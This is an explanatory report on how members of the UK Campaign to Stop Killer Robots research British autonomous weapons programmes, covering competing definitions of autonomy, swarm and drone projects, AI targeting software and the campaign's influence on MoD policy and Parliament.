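# Research by UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Members on British Autonomous Weapons Programmes

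## Who investigates Britain's autonomous weapons work, and how?

The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (the UK coalition) is a network of British organisations that want new international law on autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Some members also investigate which companies, universities and government laboratories are developing the technology for such weapons in Britain, and who pays them. Much of this work concerns the Ministry of Defence (MoD), which for years stated that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. The researchers think the MoD was nevertheless funding components that could be used to build one. Both claims can be true, depending on what "autonomous" means, and much of the argument is about how to define it.

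### The coalition and its members

The British network grew out of Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that activists formed in October 2012 and launched in April 2013, according to Human Rights Watch (2013), its first coordinator. Fortune's *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs of New NGO Campaign* describes the London launch, where a life-size talking robot stood outside Parliament beside a robotics professor and a Nobel Peace Prize winner. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy and law, led the campaign in Britain. The government had already promised that weapons would always remain under human control, and Article 36 wanted ministers to explain what that meant. IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* quotes its demand for "meaningful human control over every individual attack". The coalition has used meaningful human control as its standard ever since,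 which roughly means that people must understand and be able to limit what a weapon attacks, where and when.

The campaign's British membership has changed over time. Article 36's *UK should be at the forefront of international discussions* (2015) reproduces a letter to the Foreign Secretary from five UK-based members: Article 36, the United Nations Association – UK (UNA-UK), the Acronym Institute for Disarmament Diplomacy, Action on Armed Violence and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The steering committee that signed *The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robot's letter to Government* (2021) consisted of Amnesty International UK, Article 36, Drone Wars UK, UNA-UK and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom UK (WILPF UK). Griffiths, Andrés Sánchez and colleagues list the same five in *Stop Killer Robots in UK Universities* (September 2022). Drone Wars UK did not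 sign the 2015 letter, but describes itself in *Drone Wars and 'Killer Robots'* as a founder member of both the British and the international campaigns.

By 2025 the coalition had its own website and a spokesperson, Andy Bailey, who spoke at a Westminster roundtable that UNA-UK reported on. That August Elizabeth Minor, who had signed the 2021 letter on behalf of Article 36, became head of policy at Stop Killer Robots. Stop Killer Robots' wider British membership includes the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and Scientists for Global Responsibility.

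Drone Wars UK does most of the research on British military programmes. Article 36 contributes analysis of definitions and treaty proposals. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Richard Moyes, one of its staff, told a House of Lords committee that he also coordinated the international campaign. WILPF UK's website carries a 2021 coalition paper on technical problems across the life of an autonomous weapon, but its argument is general and it does not study British projects. Amnesty International UK (2020) issued a guide for student groups, with demands to put to their universities. UNA-UK hosts the coalition. A team of student fellows produced the 2022 study of universities in the coalition's name, and Drone Wars UK's researcher Peter Burt contributed to it.

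### How Drone Wars UK works

Drone Wars UK is a small organisation that began in 2010 to research and campaign on armed drones, which it regards as a danger to global peace and security. The Open Society Foundations, the philanthropic network of the financier George Soros, gave a grant for its survey of British research, Burt's *Off the Leash* (2018). The organisation openly opposes autonomous weapons. Burt concluded in 2018 that nobody should develop or deploy lethal autonomous drones, and told the Lords in April 2023, in *Written Evidence (AIW0008)*, that no autonomous weapon could ever be "safe, reliable, and accountable". Drone Wars UK still protests as well as doing research, and supported a demonstration at the gates of the US air base at Fairford in March 2026 (Drone Wars UK, *Stop the bombing*, 2026).

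An organisation with these views will probably interpret an ambiguous research contract in the worst light, and readers can reasonably allow for that. But many of Burt's footnotes cite the MoD's own publications or company announcements, so sceptics can check those facts even if they dispute the conclusions drawn from them.

*Off the Leash* starts with a list of functions a military system might perform on its own, compiled by Vincent Boulanin for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The list covers moving, managing the system's own faults and power, working with other machines or people, gathering intelligence, and using force. Each function breaks down into tasks, such as collision avoidance or target tracking, and Burt used these tasks to list the technologies to look for.

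He then read official strategies to see which of these technologies the MoD wanted and which bodies were responsible. Two of these bodies recur throughout the coalition's research. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the MoD agency that runs and commissions military research, and the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA) funds outside research for the MoD through competitions. Competition notices are useful because the funder must tell applicants what it wants. "Beyond Battery Power", a DASA competition of January 2017, offered £1.5 million for small power sources that could keep portable robots moving and sensing for days instead of minutes. Nothing in the notice concerns weapons, but a drone that stays up for days would have many military uses, and the coalition and its critics can disagree in good faith about items like this.

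Burt used Freedom of Information (FOI) Act requests to get information that public notices did not provide. A reply from the MoD in November 2017 showed 20 Dstl-funded projects in command, communications, intelligence and data analysis. The defence company QinetiQ had contracts on eight of them and BAE Systems on seven, and 14 universities also had contracts. Burt used company news releases and the trade press to find out what particular projects had built, and took statements of policy from government replies to select committees and written answers to members of Parliament. Burt also cites one unnamed informant at Dstl for a passage on the laboratory's in-house AI work, so readers cannot verify that passage.

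Griffiths and colleagues applied a similar approach to 13 academic institutions between July 2021 and March 2022. Their student fellows searched the web for projects, interviewed some researchers and university representatives, and graded each project by the risk that its results would end up in an autonomous weapon. A "higher" grade went to work that had a weapons, targeting or swarming purpose, could increase the automation of weapons, and was funded by an MoD agency or a contractor with a record in military autonomy. The example given is a project to improve sensors, funded by a multinational defence contractor. Software for self-driving cars would be "medium" and a study of regulation "lower", while a project with a one-sentence public description went into a separate category for insufficient information. The grades are judgements about purpose and funding, not findings that anyone has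 traced a project's results into a weapon.

These methods miss a lot, as Burt acknowledged when he called his survey a "peep behind the curtain". The Freedom of Information Act lets departments withhold material whose release would harm defence. Web pages also disappear. Burt read one page on a Dstl drone programme in a search engine's stored copy because the original had gone offline. Company brochures are poor evidence of how autonomous a system is. The MoD warned its staff in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) that manufacturers often describe as autonomous what the British military would consider merely automated.

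Burt asked the MoD for a list of weapons already in service that can select targets automatically. The MoD replied on 30 November 2017 that it held no central list, so he compiled an illustrative appendix himself, mostly of missiles. If the MoD regards automatic target selection as ordinary automation, it has little reason to count these weapons separately, so its reply does not prove concealment.

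### Two definitions and one drone

*Off the Leash* uses the 2016 definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the body that promotes the laws of war. Under this definition, an autonomous weapon system is any weapon with "autonomy in its critical functions", meaning that it can select and attack targets without human intervention. "Select" includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and "attack" includes damaging or neutralising it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how such a weapon works. A person activates it, its sensors collect information from the surroundings, and it applies force when that information fits a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The weapon does not have to use artificial intelligence.

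The MoD's 2017 doctrine instead defines an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which can choose among several courses of action "without depending on human oversight and control". The doctrine calls a system automated if it responds to its sensors by following a predefined set of rules, so that anyone who knows the rules can predict its output.

Suppose an officer wants to destroy the armoured vehicles in a valley. The officer marks a square on the map, five kilometres on each side, sets a one-hour time limit, picks the stored profile of one type of vehicle and launches a drone. Nobody touches the controls after that. The drone flies back and forth over the square, compares its sensor readings with the profile, and strikes when the match is close enough.

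Under the ICRC definition, this drone is an autonomous weapon because it selects the vehicle and attacks it. At launch, the officer does not know which vehicle it will hit, or exactly when or where. Under the MoD definition, the drone is automated rather than autonomous, because it searches, compares and strikes according to rules. It does not understand why the officer wants the vehicles destroyed, and it could never conclude that destroying the bridge would serve that purpose better.

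Someone who knows the rules can predict that the drone will strike whatever matches the profile, but not what will match, which might include a captured vehicle full of prisoners or a farm machine with a similar shape. The MoD uses "predictable" to describe how the mechanism behaves, while the ICRC is worried about the outcome on the ground. If the drone recognises vehicles by machine learning, in which software derives its own patterns from example images, it seems to fit neither of the MoD's two definitions, because nobody wrote down the rules in advance and the drone still doesn't understand anyone's intent.

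The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022) describes the British Brimstone missile, which operators can program to search a specific area and to identify, track and strike vehicles there. The briefing also gives the definition of autonomy used by Dstl, which is part of the MoD. Under that definition, an autonomous system uses AI to determine its own course of action, which requires much less of the system than understanding a commander's intent.

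The ICRC definition also has a drawback, because it is broad enough to cover mines, some loitering munitions (weapons that circle over an area until they find a target, then destroy themselves in hitting it) and the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles. Showing that a weapon is autonomous in this sense therefore doesn't show that it is new or unlawful. Burt did not apply the definition consistently in 2018. After adopting it, he wrote that "truly autonomous" weapons did not yet exist, and excluded the Phalanx ship-defence gun because people kept control over its use of force. The ICRC counts guns of that kind as autonomous weapons, or as having autonomous modes. By 2023 Burt had moved to Article 36's approach, which accepts the broad category but would ban weapons that target people or that people cannot effectively control, and regulate the rest.

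### Which functions, and where the human stands

Burt prefers to assess autonomy function by function rather than for the machine as a whole, because some autonomous functions, such as a drone landing itself, worry hardly anyone. Flying, navigating and loitering are non-critical functions, while target recognition, tracking and firing are critical because they lead directly to the use of force. Intelligence gathering is harder to classify, because the same software can map a road or find a bombing target on it. Burt reports the objection that looking at functions singly could make piecemeal automation seem normal, and he does not claim that any one model is sufficient.

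The other common model is based on the human operator's role. With a human in the loop, the officer's drone finds a vehicle, sends back a picture and waits for a command to fire. With a human on the loop, it strikes unless the officer overrides it. With the human out of the loop, it behaves as in the original example. The airframe, sensors and recognition software can be identical in all three cases. In its 2017 doctrine, the MoD described a drone of the first kind, which searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor. The MoD treated a strike that a human then authorised as no different from one by a crewed aircraft. Burt worries that a technical upgrade could remove the need for approval.

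The loop model is easy to understand, but it can make a weapon seem to be under more human control than it is. An operator with a few seconds to approve a target is formally in the loop, but UNA-UK reports that panellists at the 2025 roundtable agreed this falls short of meaningful control.

### How the MoD could have "no intention"

The MoD's high bar for autonomy was reasonable in itself. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) describes an MoD concept note according to which "autonomy", in ethical and legal discussion, implies agency, which no machine will have for the foreseeable future. The problem was the pledge the MoD based on this high bar. Its 2017 doctrine stated that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them", but added that such systems did not exist and might never exist. The MoD was therefore ruling out only weapons that it thought might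 never be possible. Article 36 pointed out that a statement of this kind could sound progressive without constraining anything.

The same doctrine called for "increasing automation, not autonomy" to improve British capabilities. In the doctrine's terms, software that recognises vehicles or coordinates a group of drones is automation, so the MoD could pay for it through Dstl and DASA without breaking its word. The coalition regards such work as building-block technology, meaning components that are not weapons but could form part of an autonomous one.

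The MoD also promised that British weapons would always be under human control. But its doctrine explained this partly by saying that "there is always a person involved in setting appropriate parameters", which the officer in the example did by setting a map square, a time limit and a profile. Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* complained that the MoD had given no clearer threshold. However, the doctrine also required commanders to verify targets before any attack by a remotely piloted aircraft, and in 2013 the government had said that no planned offensive system would attack without involving a human. The MoD's definition of autonomy did not rule out the officer's drone, though nothing here suggests that the MoD wanted one. In 2018 a Lords committee pressed the MoD to adopt a definition closer to other countries'. The MoD has since withdrawn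 the doctrine, as Watts notes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*.

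## What has it found about swarms, loitering munitions and AI targeting?

Nobody can steer twenty drones at once, so in a swarm, software keeps the drones apart and divides the work among them while the operator gives orders to the group. The coalition's researchers therefore follow swarm projects even when the drones carry only cameras. If the armed forces later fit weapons, the operator will have to either approve each strike, which gets harder as the swarm grows, or approve the mission and leave the individual strikes to the software.

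### Swarms

In 2016 the MoD opened a competition, "Many drones make light work", to find ways for one operator to control more than 20 drones. *XLUUVs, Swarms, and STARTLE*, a May 2020 update from Drone Wars UK, reported that DASA was by then funding research on swarms of 10 to 20 cheap drones. DASA had hired a consortium led by the drone company Blue Bear Systems Research, with partners including Airbus and Durham University, to demonstrate a swarm for the military. The demonstration was still to come, so the update could describe the swarm's purpose but not its performance.

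In February 2019, before the results were in, the Defence Secretary, Gavin Williamson, announced squadrons of networked drones that would confuse and overwhelm enemy air defences. The RAF re-formed 216 Squadron to work out tactics for them. The squadron missed its deadline of the end of 2019 but was running by May 2020.

Drone Wars UK wrote that the MoD did not intend any of these projects to produce a "killer robot" directly. It argued that the projects were building blocks, and that the MoD could arm many of the systems and let them operate beyond human control "with relatively little difficulty". The building-block argument fits the contracts, but the claim about difficulty is an engineering judgement, and the update cites no test or expert to support it. Software that keeps twenty drones in formation, for example, does not help them identify targets.

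In December 2022 a joint British and American taskforce tested its "AI toolbox" on Salisbury Plain. According to Drone Wars UK, AI controlled several of Blue Bear's Ghost drones, and the team updated the AI during the trial. Flying is a non-critical function, so AI control of the flight did not in itself make the Ghosts autonomous weapons, although Drone Wars UK presented the trial as a push towards killer robots. The updating may matter more in the long run, because a weapon whose software changes in the field is no longer exactly the version its testers approved.

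Swarms have since moved from research competitions into the main defence budget. *The Defence Investment Plan*, published on 30 June 2026, sets aside £50 million for payloads that aircraft can launch in flight, such as swarms of small drones. AI-enabled swarms are also one of four tasks for Taskforce RAID, a new unit with £100 million over four years to get AI to the armed forces quickly. Neither entry specifies what a swarm's operator would have to approve.

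### Drones that fly with crewed aircraft

Autonomous Collaborative Platforms is the RAF's name for drones that behave autonomously and work with other aircraft. Drone Wars UK's *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* examined the RAF's 2024 strategy for them. The strategy sorts the drones into tiers by how willing the RAF is to lose them. Tier 1 drones are disposable and last for one or a few missions. The RAF expects Tier 2 drones to survive but can accept losses, while losing a Tier 3 drone would significantly affect how the RAF fights. The RAF also expects greater autonomy to let each remote operator command more drones.

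The RAF promised an operational Tier 1 drone by the end of 2024 and Tier 2 drones in its combat force by 2030. It unveiled its first collaborative drone, StormShroud, in May 2025, missing the first deadline by at least four months. StormShroud is a jammer and does not fire at anything. It supports F-35B and Typhoon pilots by "blinding enemy radars", according to the RAF, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Drones, fighters, armored vehicles* (2026).

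The second date also looks doubtful. The investment plan provides £300 million to start work on a larger, jet-powered combat drone. A demonstrator (an experimental aircraft) is due to fly "by at least 2030", with an operational version to follow as soon as possible. If this is the RAF's main Tier 2 aircraft, the RAF may have only a test aircraft by the year it had promised a working force. An earlier project for a cheap combat drone was meant to fly a demonstrator by 2022. Drone Wars UK reports that the RAF has put its Tier 3 plans on hold until it knows how much money it will have.

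The new drone, which ministers have named StormFighter, would carry missiles. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) names BAE Systems and Boeing as companies offering designs. So far the RAF has funded a jammer and a jet that has not yet been built, and neither is evidence of a drone that picks its own targets.

The navy's programmes have grown in a similar way. In March 2020 DASA paid MSubs £1 million to refit a crewed submarine as a test vessel for large uncrewed ones, which the navy hoped could stay underwater for three months, gather intelligence and report hostile targets to a base. The navy was also testing STARTLE, software from Roke Manor Research that continuously monitors and assesses possible threats to a ship. Drone Wars UK published a report on maritime drones, *The Next Wave*, in 2024. In 2026 the government committed at least £1.3 billion to a "hybrid"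 fleet and aimed to have large uncrewed submarines and a prototype uncrewed missile vessel in service by 2030. Lee points out in *Professor Peter Lee writes for the Conversation* that the government also shelved a planned destroyer in favour of at least six ships that will act as hubs for drones. A submarine that reports a target leaves the decision to attack to people ashore. Human control over the missile vessel will depend largely on who can order a launch and what happens if the radio link fails.

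### Loitering munitions and one-way attack drones

Drone Wars UK has documented purchases of these weapons more thoroughly than their autonomy. In 2025 it reported that the government had given the American company Anduril a £30 million contract that March to supply Altius 600m and 700m drones to Ukraine. In the same article it profiled the HX-2, a one-way attack drone about a metre long with a range of up to 100 kilometres. The German company Helsing was producing 6,000 of them for Ukraine. Helsing claimed that onboard AI helped the drone resist jamming and that users could assemble several into a swarm.

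Resistance to jamming is easy to confuse with autonomous targeting. A jammer can cut a drone off from satellite navigation and from its operator. Software can replace satellite navigation by comparing the camera's view with a stored map, and can partly make up for the loss of the operator by following a vehicle that the operator marked before the link failed. A person has still chosen that vehicle, whereas a drone that searches an area for a type of vehicle, like the officer's drone in the valley, selects the target itself.

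Helsing's claim about jamming, as Drone Wars UK relays it, does not establish that the HX-2 works in this last way. The coalition still has reason to ask whether it does, because the same camera and processor could support all three functions. Jamming also gives armies a motive to let the drone choose its target, since an operator who has lost the link cannot approve a new target or call off an attack.

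Drone Wars UK predicted in 2025 that Britain was "highly likely" to order Helsing's HX-2. That forecast remains unconfirmed, and the group's September 2026 survey of British programmes does not mention an order. The government has budgeted at least £210 million for long-range one-way munitions and attack drones, but the entry for that spending does not name a supplier. Helsing won work on British targeting software in January 2026, but that is a different product.

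The same budget contains £220 million for up to 24 armed autonomous drones to fly alongside the Army's Apache helicopters by 2030, and £400 million for cheap, expendable autonomous systems and weapons. These commitments are much larger than the Altius contract. "Autonomous" in a budget heading can mean anything from automatic flight to target selection, so the headings alone don't show which decisions will be left to the weapons.

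### From sensor to weapon

The coalition's most recent work concerns software that helps people choose targets for ordinary weapons. The MoD is building a Digital Targeting Web, a set of linked systems that will carry data between the armed services. In an example from POST, Parliament's science and technology office, a ground radar detects a suspected tank. The network alerts a commander and shows that a reconnaissance drone is near enough to check. The drone confirms the tank's position, and software then matches the tank with the best weapon nearby, which might be artillery, a friendly tank or an armed drone.

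POST describes the web as decision support for human operators. In another of its examples, people at a headquarters confirm that drones are attacking a base and order a jet to shoot them down. The tank example stops at the choice of weapon, before the order to fire, which is the coalition's main concern.

Project Asgard is the Army's part of the web. Soldiers tried a prototype in Estonia in 2025, and the Army expects Asgard to make it ten times more lethal over ten years. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *UK DIP 2026* that hundreds of soldiers used the web as part of Asgard in an exercise in May 2026. In *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, Drone Wars UK quoted a reporter who described "semi-autonomous target recommendation tools" after attending an MoD briefing. If such tools wait for a person's decision, a human remains in the loop.

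In January 2026 the MoD named 26 companies that would develop Asgard's decision software over four years, including Anduril, Helsing, QinetiQ and Leonardo. Drone Wars UK examined the tender and found five areas of work, from organising data to supplying ready-trained AI models. One area covers computing at the "edge", where a drone or vehicle processes its own sensor data instead of sending it to a headquarters. This keeps the system working when communications fail and makes it technically easier to bypass the headquarters.

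### Where a person approves but has less control

Time is the simplest problem. In *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), Tollast, Sylvia and Savill of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, mention a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, or one every 29 seconds. Ten people sharing the work without a break would have less than five minutes for each target, including any check for civilians nearby.

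Software also influences the choice of target before an officer makes it. Richard Barrons, a retired general who co-wrote the government's 2025 defence review, told MPs that the web would help with "ranking targets and allocating them to weapons systems". An officer who approves the top target on such a list may know little about the lower-ranked ones or why the software put them there.

People also do not always check what they approve. On 28 February 2026 American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 157 people, most of them children. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) draws on a Bloomberg investigation in which unnamed American officials said staff had reassessed more than a thousand potential targets in days, where earlier campaigns had allowed weeks or months. The officials said some staff relied too much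 on the AI in the Maven Smart System, the American targeting platform, and expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. The school had once been part of a military site, but a wall had separated the two for at least nine years.

The Minab case is American and the Pentagon has not published its findings, so it cannot show how British staff would behave. Tollast and colleagues note that others have blamed human error. Both accounts may be right, since trusting software to catch old data is itself a human error. The case is still good evidence that formal human approval can fail when people work fast and assume the machine has done the checking. Drone Wars UK also calculates that a 1% failure rate on 1,000 targets would harm civilians in ten incidents a day, but this is only an illustration because nobody has measured the rate.

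Tollast and colleagues found support for the coalition's concern in the MoD's own material. One principle in slides the MoD showed to industry in March 2026 was "automation by default, human by exception". Another was that assurance, legal, ethical and security work "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". The RUSI researchers objected that safeguards inherently slow a process down because each one adds a step. They also described how a satellite could detect a target and a drone could investigate and instantly send the coordinates to an artillery unit, without human intervention. This was a possible use of the technology, and they did not report that Britain had adopted it. According to Drone Wars UK, the *Financial Times* reported during the summer that the military was considering lethal strikes without human approval.

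Action on Armed Violence, a British member of the campaign in 2015, published three articles on the subject by Iain Overton in autumn 2026. *AI Weapons and the Danger of Losing Human Control* argues that civilian protection and accountability become more urgent questions as targeting systems get harder to understand. *Britain's military AI revolution* criticises secrecy, dependence on private contractors and weak safeguards. *Autonomous military targeting*, published on 13 November, adds that the MoD fails to record civilian harm.

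The point about records is the most useful of these because it suggests a test. If the MoD does not count the civilians its strikes harm now, it will have no baseline for judging whether AI increases or reduces that harm. That would also undermine the government's own argument that AI makes weapons more accurate.

### Counting programmes and money

Between January and early June 2026, Drone Wars UK published an undated post listing 26 MoD programmes that use AI for warfighting, alongside *Killing By Code*, a briefing on the data company Palantir. The list includes Asgard, STARTLE, the RAF's collaborative drones, a virtual assistant for the planned Tempest fighter, and projects for intelligence analysis and cyber warfare. The MoD refused to give Drone Wars UK or the national press any details of three RAF programmes, Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon. Their purpose is not clear from their names,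 and the refusal is not evidence that they involve weapons.

Drone Wars UK believed that nobody had published such a list before. It had obtained a longer list through an FOI request in 2023, with 73 AI projects that included routine office software. The MoD had claimed to have more than 200 projects, but admitted to Drone Wars UK that it had never held a list that long and had extrapolated the figure from about 140 activities counted in 2019. The 2026 list is easier to use because it concentrates on warfighting and gives the current state of each programme.

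On 1 September 2026 Drone Wars UK reported that the new investment plan included £5 billion for military drones, over £5 billion for military AI and £1.8 billion for the Digital Targeting Web over four years. The figures for drones and the targeting web appear in the plan. The drone money also covers much besides weapons, including £1.1 billion for mine hunting and £310 million for a development and testing centre. About £1.1 billion is for the Apache drones, one-way attack drones, expendable Army systems and the combat jet. An unstated share of the navy's money will go to the uncrewed missile vessels.

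The AI figure is harder to confirm. In its section on AI, the government itemises only £300 million: £100 million each for Taskforce RAID and a programme of decision-support software, £80 million for command software on land and £20 million for underwater surveillance. It says much more AI spending is within larger programmes such as the targeting web. A total above £5 billion is possible, but it depends on how much of those programmes one counts as AI, and could include money already listed under other headings.

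Drone Wars UK also described the rise in annual military spending from £54 billion to £80 billion as 27%, but in cash terms it is 48%. The 27% is the government's figure, which is adjusted for inflation and starts from 2023/24.

### The case for going faster

The government defends this by pointing to Ukraine, where it believes cheap, precise weapons in large numbers now dominate and "speed is decisive". Tollast and colleagues show why officers find the argument persuasive. The Army wants a single brigade to be able to defeat a Russian combined arms army, a far larger force. One such army recently had 170 drone crews, and its headquarters alone could present another 40 to 45 targets, many of them moving or hiding. Staff who compare maps and radio reports by hand would struggle to keep up. Some practitioners the RUSI researchers interviewed went further and questioned strict legal and ethical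 safeguards, on the grounds that Britain's enemies would not observe them.

Other criticism from analysts concerns delivery, and the risk that the targeting web may not work in time for a war. The government promised a first working version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027, but POST found that the shared digital services beneath it were running behind schedule. RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* criticised the initiative for having no end state or distinct outcomes. By November 2026, in *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, Noah Sylvia of RUSI saw strong foundations but continuing gaps, and wanted its leaders to have more authority, more skilled staff and clearer funding.

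Tollast and colleagues also doubt that faster targeting is always the right goal. Units that can find and strike targets by themselves may spend their reconnaissance and ammunition on whatever is closest. Some evidence from Ukraine suggests that hunting enemy drone crews can divert effort from supply depots and railways, whose destruction would do the enemy more damage. Their paper had funding from Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales, and Leonardo is one of the 26 Asgard contractors. The sponsors did not obviously soften the paper, since it criticises the MoD's attitude to safeguards as sharply as Drone Wars UK does. Not all outside analysts want safeguards to give way to speed. In October, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) called for limits on the same programmes that the new government was promoting.

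## How were the findings used, and did policy change?

Burt ended *Off the Leash* in November 2018 with eight recommendations. The main one was that Britain should help secure a mandate by the end of 2019 to negotiate a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN agreement that restricts indiscriminate or excessively injurious weapons. He also asked the MoD to bring its definition of autonomy into line with other countries', and the government to publish an annual list of the military AI and autonomy research it funds, with budgets. Another recommendation was to study how AI could spot early signs of armed conflict, with as much money as Dstl spends on AI research.

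The 2019 deadline passed without a mandate. The demand about the definition is more useful for judging influence because the dates are clear. In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence called the MoD's definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments and asked for a new one by the end of the year. The government replied in June that it had no plans to change the definition. Burt's report came out five months after that refusal and quoted both documents, so it drew on the peers' criticism and cannot have prompted it. Other campaigners may still have influenced the committee, as Article 36 had been pressing ministers about human control since 2013.

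### The universities

The coalition launched its university campaign online on 2 September 2020, with students from 12 universities. Healy writes in *UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launches universities campaign* that the campaign aimed to get universities to sign a pledge drafted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology. Signatories promise not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Amnesty International UK's *Stop Killer Robots Activism Toolkit* also told students to ask for a written policy, measures to carry it out, and steps to make researchers aware of how their technology might be used.

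At the launch, Moyes warned the students that this would be hard because much of the relevant research, such as work on object recognition, also has civilian uses. The coalition therefore asked for safeguards as well as promises. Griffiths and colleagues identified 65 research programmes at risk of contributing to autonomous weapons and suggested ethics committees, risk assessments and contract clauses against harmful uses.

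In October 2022 the campaign wrote to the heads of all 13 institutions in that study. Nico Edwards, a doctoral student who had contributed to the study, described the results in Responsible Science (2023), published by Scientists for Global Responsibility. Few of the 13 had replied. Students had also tried petitions, open letters and student union motions, which the universities had either ignored or answered by pointing to existing ethics rules. Edwards wrote that the efforts had been "to little avail", and this is believable because a contributor to the study had reason to report a success.

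Edwards named no university that had adopted the policy the campaign wanted. Later debates at some of the 13 were about investments. In June 2024, Edinburgh's governing body was open to counting AI targeting among the controversial weapons it might avoid investing in, according to *A statement from the University Court* (2024). It asked for more work first, partly because there was no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Critics quoted in the Morning Star accused Birmingham of weakening its ban on investing in arms companies. These rules concern the shares a university owns, so a laboratory could work on drone swarms for Dstl under any of them.

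### Allies in Parliament

In summer 2021 the coalition set up an informal group of parliamentarians. UNA-UK's *Parliamentary champions for action on autonomous weapons* names ten members, drawn from the four biggest parties, the Church of England and the unaffiliated peers. They include Lord Browne, a former Defence Secretary, and Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords AI committee. Members receive briefings and invitations, but joining does not commit them to any policy. Drone Wars UK's *Urge your MP to oppose Killer Robots* supplies a letter constituents can send asking their MP to join.

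The pledge for MPs, Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary pledge*, goes further. Its signatories promise to support their governments in negotiating new international law that "rejects the automation of killing". Stop Killer Robots says more than 150 parliamentarians worldwide have signed, but that total does not show how many are in the UK Parliament.

UNA-UK's *Summary of recent UK parliamentary engagement on autonomous weapons* counts more than 20 parliamentary questions and 10 spoken interventions over about two years. In November 2021 Browne proposed an amendment to the Armed Forces Bill that would have required a review of AI in weapons. The coalition's analysis was used in the debate to rebut the government, but the amendment was withdrawn. In May 2022 Lord Sentamu cited the campaign while arguing that regulation would protect scientific knowledge from misuse. These are the clearest recorded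 uses of the coalition's work in Parliament, although the campaign compiled the record itself. They got ministers to answer questions in public but did not change the law.

The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also wrote to the Defence Secretary, Ben Wallace, in a letter dated 3 December 2021 and published the next month. The signatories drew on the university research, which the student fellows had not yet finished, and asked the government to promise that publicly funded research would never be used in a lethal autonomous weapon. They were alarmed that ministers had stopped saying Britain had "no intention" of developing fully autonomous weapons and were instead promising "context-appropriate human involvement" in the use of force. They asked whether a human would always be in the loop. They also thanked officials for a "productive relationship", so the coalition evidently had access to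 policymakers.

### The 2022 policy

The MoD put the new phrase into formal policy in June 2022, when it published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* alongside its Defence AI Strategy. The policy rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. The MoD also dropped its old test of whether a machine could understand a commander's higher-level intent.

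In the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, coalition members welcomed both changes but complained that the new phrase "could mean almost anything". They wanted the MoD to require limits on how long and over what area a weapon operates, and to ensure that users understand what will trigger an attack. They also objected that the MoD had not said whether machines may automatically fire on people.

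The government told the Bishop of Oxford, in answer to a question, that people can exercise control by setting a system's operating parameters as well as by supervising it live. In the example of the drone in the valley, the officer's choices at launch might therefore be enough, even with nobody in the loop at the moment of attack, as under the 2017 doctrine. The coalition accepts that limits set in advance can contribute to meaningful human control. But the MoD gave no figures for area or duration, so a one-hour search of 25 square kilometres and a day-long search of 2,500 could both be "context-appropriate".

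The coalition claimed only that parliamentarians and civil society appeared to have helped force the government to explain itself more fully. That is plausible, since peers had been asking about exactly these points. There is better evidence that others shaped the policy's content. In *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), the government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit described developing the policy's ethical principles with the MoD. The MoD later called its AI Ethics Advisory Panel "instrumental" in developing them. The panel has members from civil society, so outside criticism may also have reached the MoD that way.

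Drone Wars UK was less impressed than the coalition as a whole. In *Fine words, Few assurances* (2022), it called the MoD's approach to the hazards of AI "conservative, unambitious, and lacking in commitment", and predicted that the MoD would use its ethical principles to deflect criticism. Burt later pointed out that the strategy aimed to "enable – rather than constrain" the adoption of AI. In its 2026 slides, the MoD told industry that safeguards must speed up operations, which supports Burt's reading.

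In February 2024, 20 months after publishing the principles, the MoD was still promising guidance on how staff should apply them. That guidance, Joint Service Publication 936, existed by the time of the 2025 Westminster roundtable. UNA-UK reports that critics thought it paid too little attention to protecting civilians and was unclear about who had been consulted.

### The Lords inquiry

In January 2023 the House of Lords set up a committee on AI in weapon systems at Clement-Jones's suggestion. The coalition had hoped for such an inquiry, and Clement-Jones, Browne and Baroness Hodgson belonged to both its parliamentary group and the new committee. This is the best evidence that the coalition's contacts mattered. However, Clement-Jones had chaired the committee that criticised the MoD's definition in 2018, three years before the group existed, so he probably did not need the coalition to interest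 him in the subject.

In written evidence in April 2023, Burt called for a treaty on Article 36's model, with a ban that would cover weapons whose target profiles come from machine learning. For the UK, he wanted an AI Act with no military exemption, an independent regulator with "real teeth", tighter export controls and a "digital Hippocratic oath" for computer scientists. He used Drone Wars UK's earlier research on air defence systems, which have shot down airliners and friendly aircraft, to show why human approval is not enough. The operators of these systems had become passive supervisors as the systems took over more tasks.

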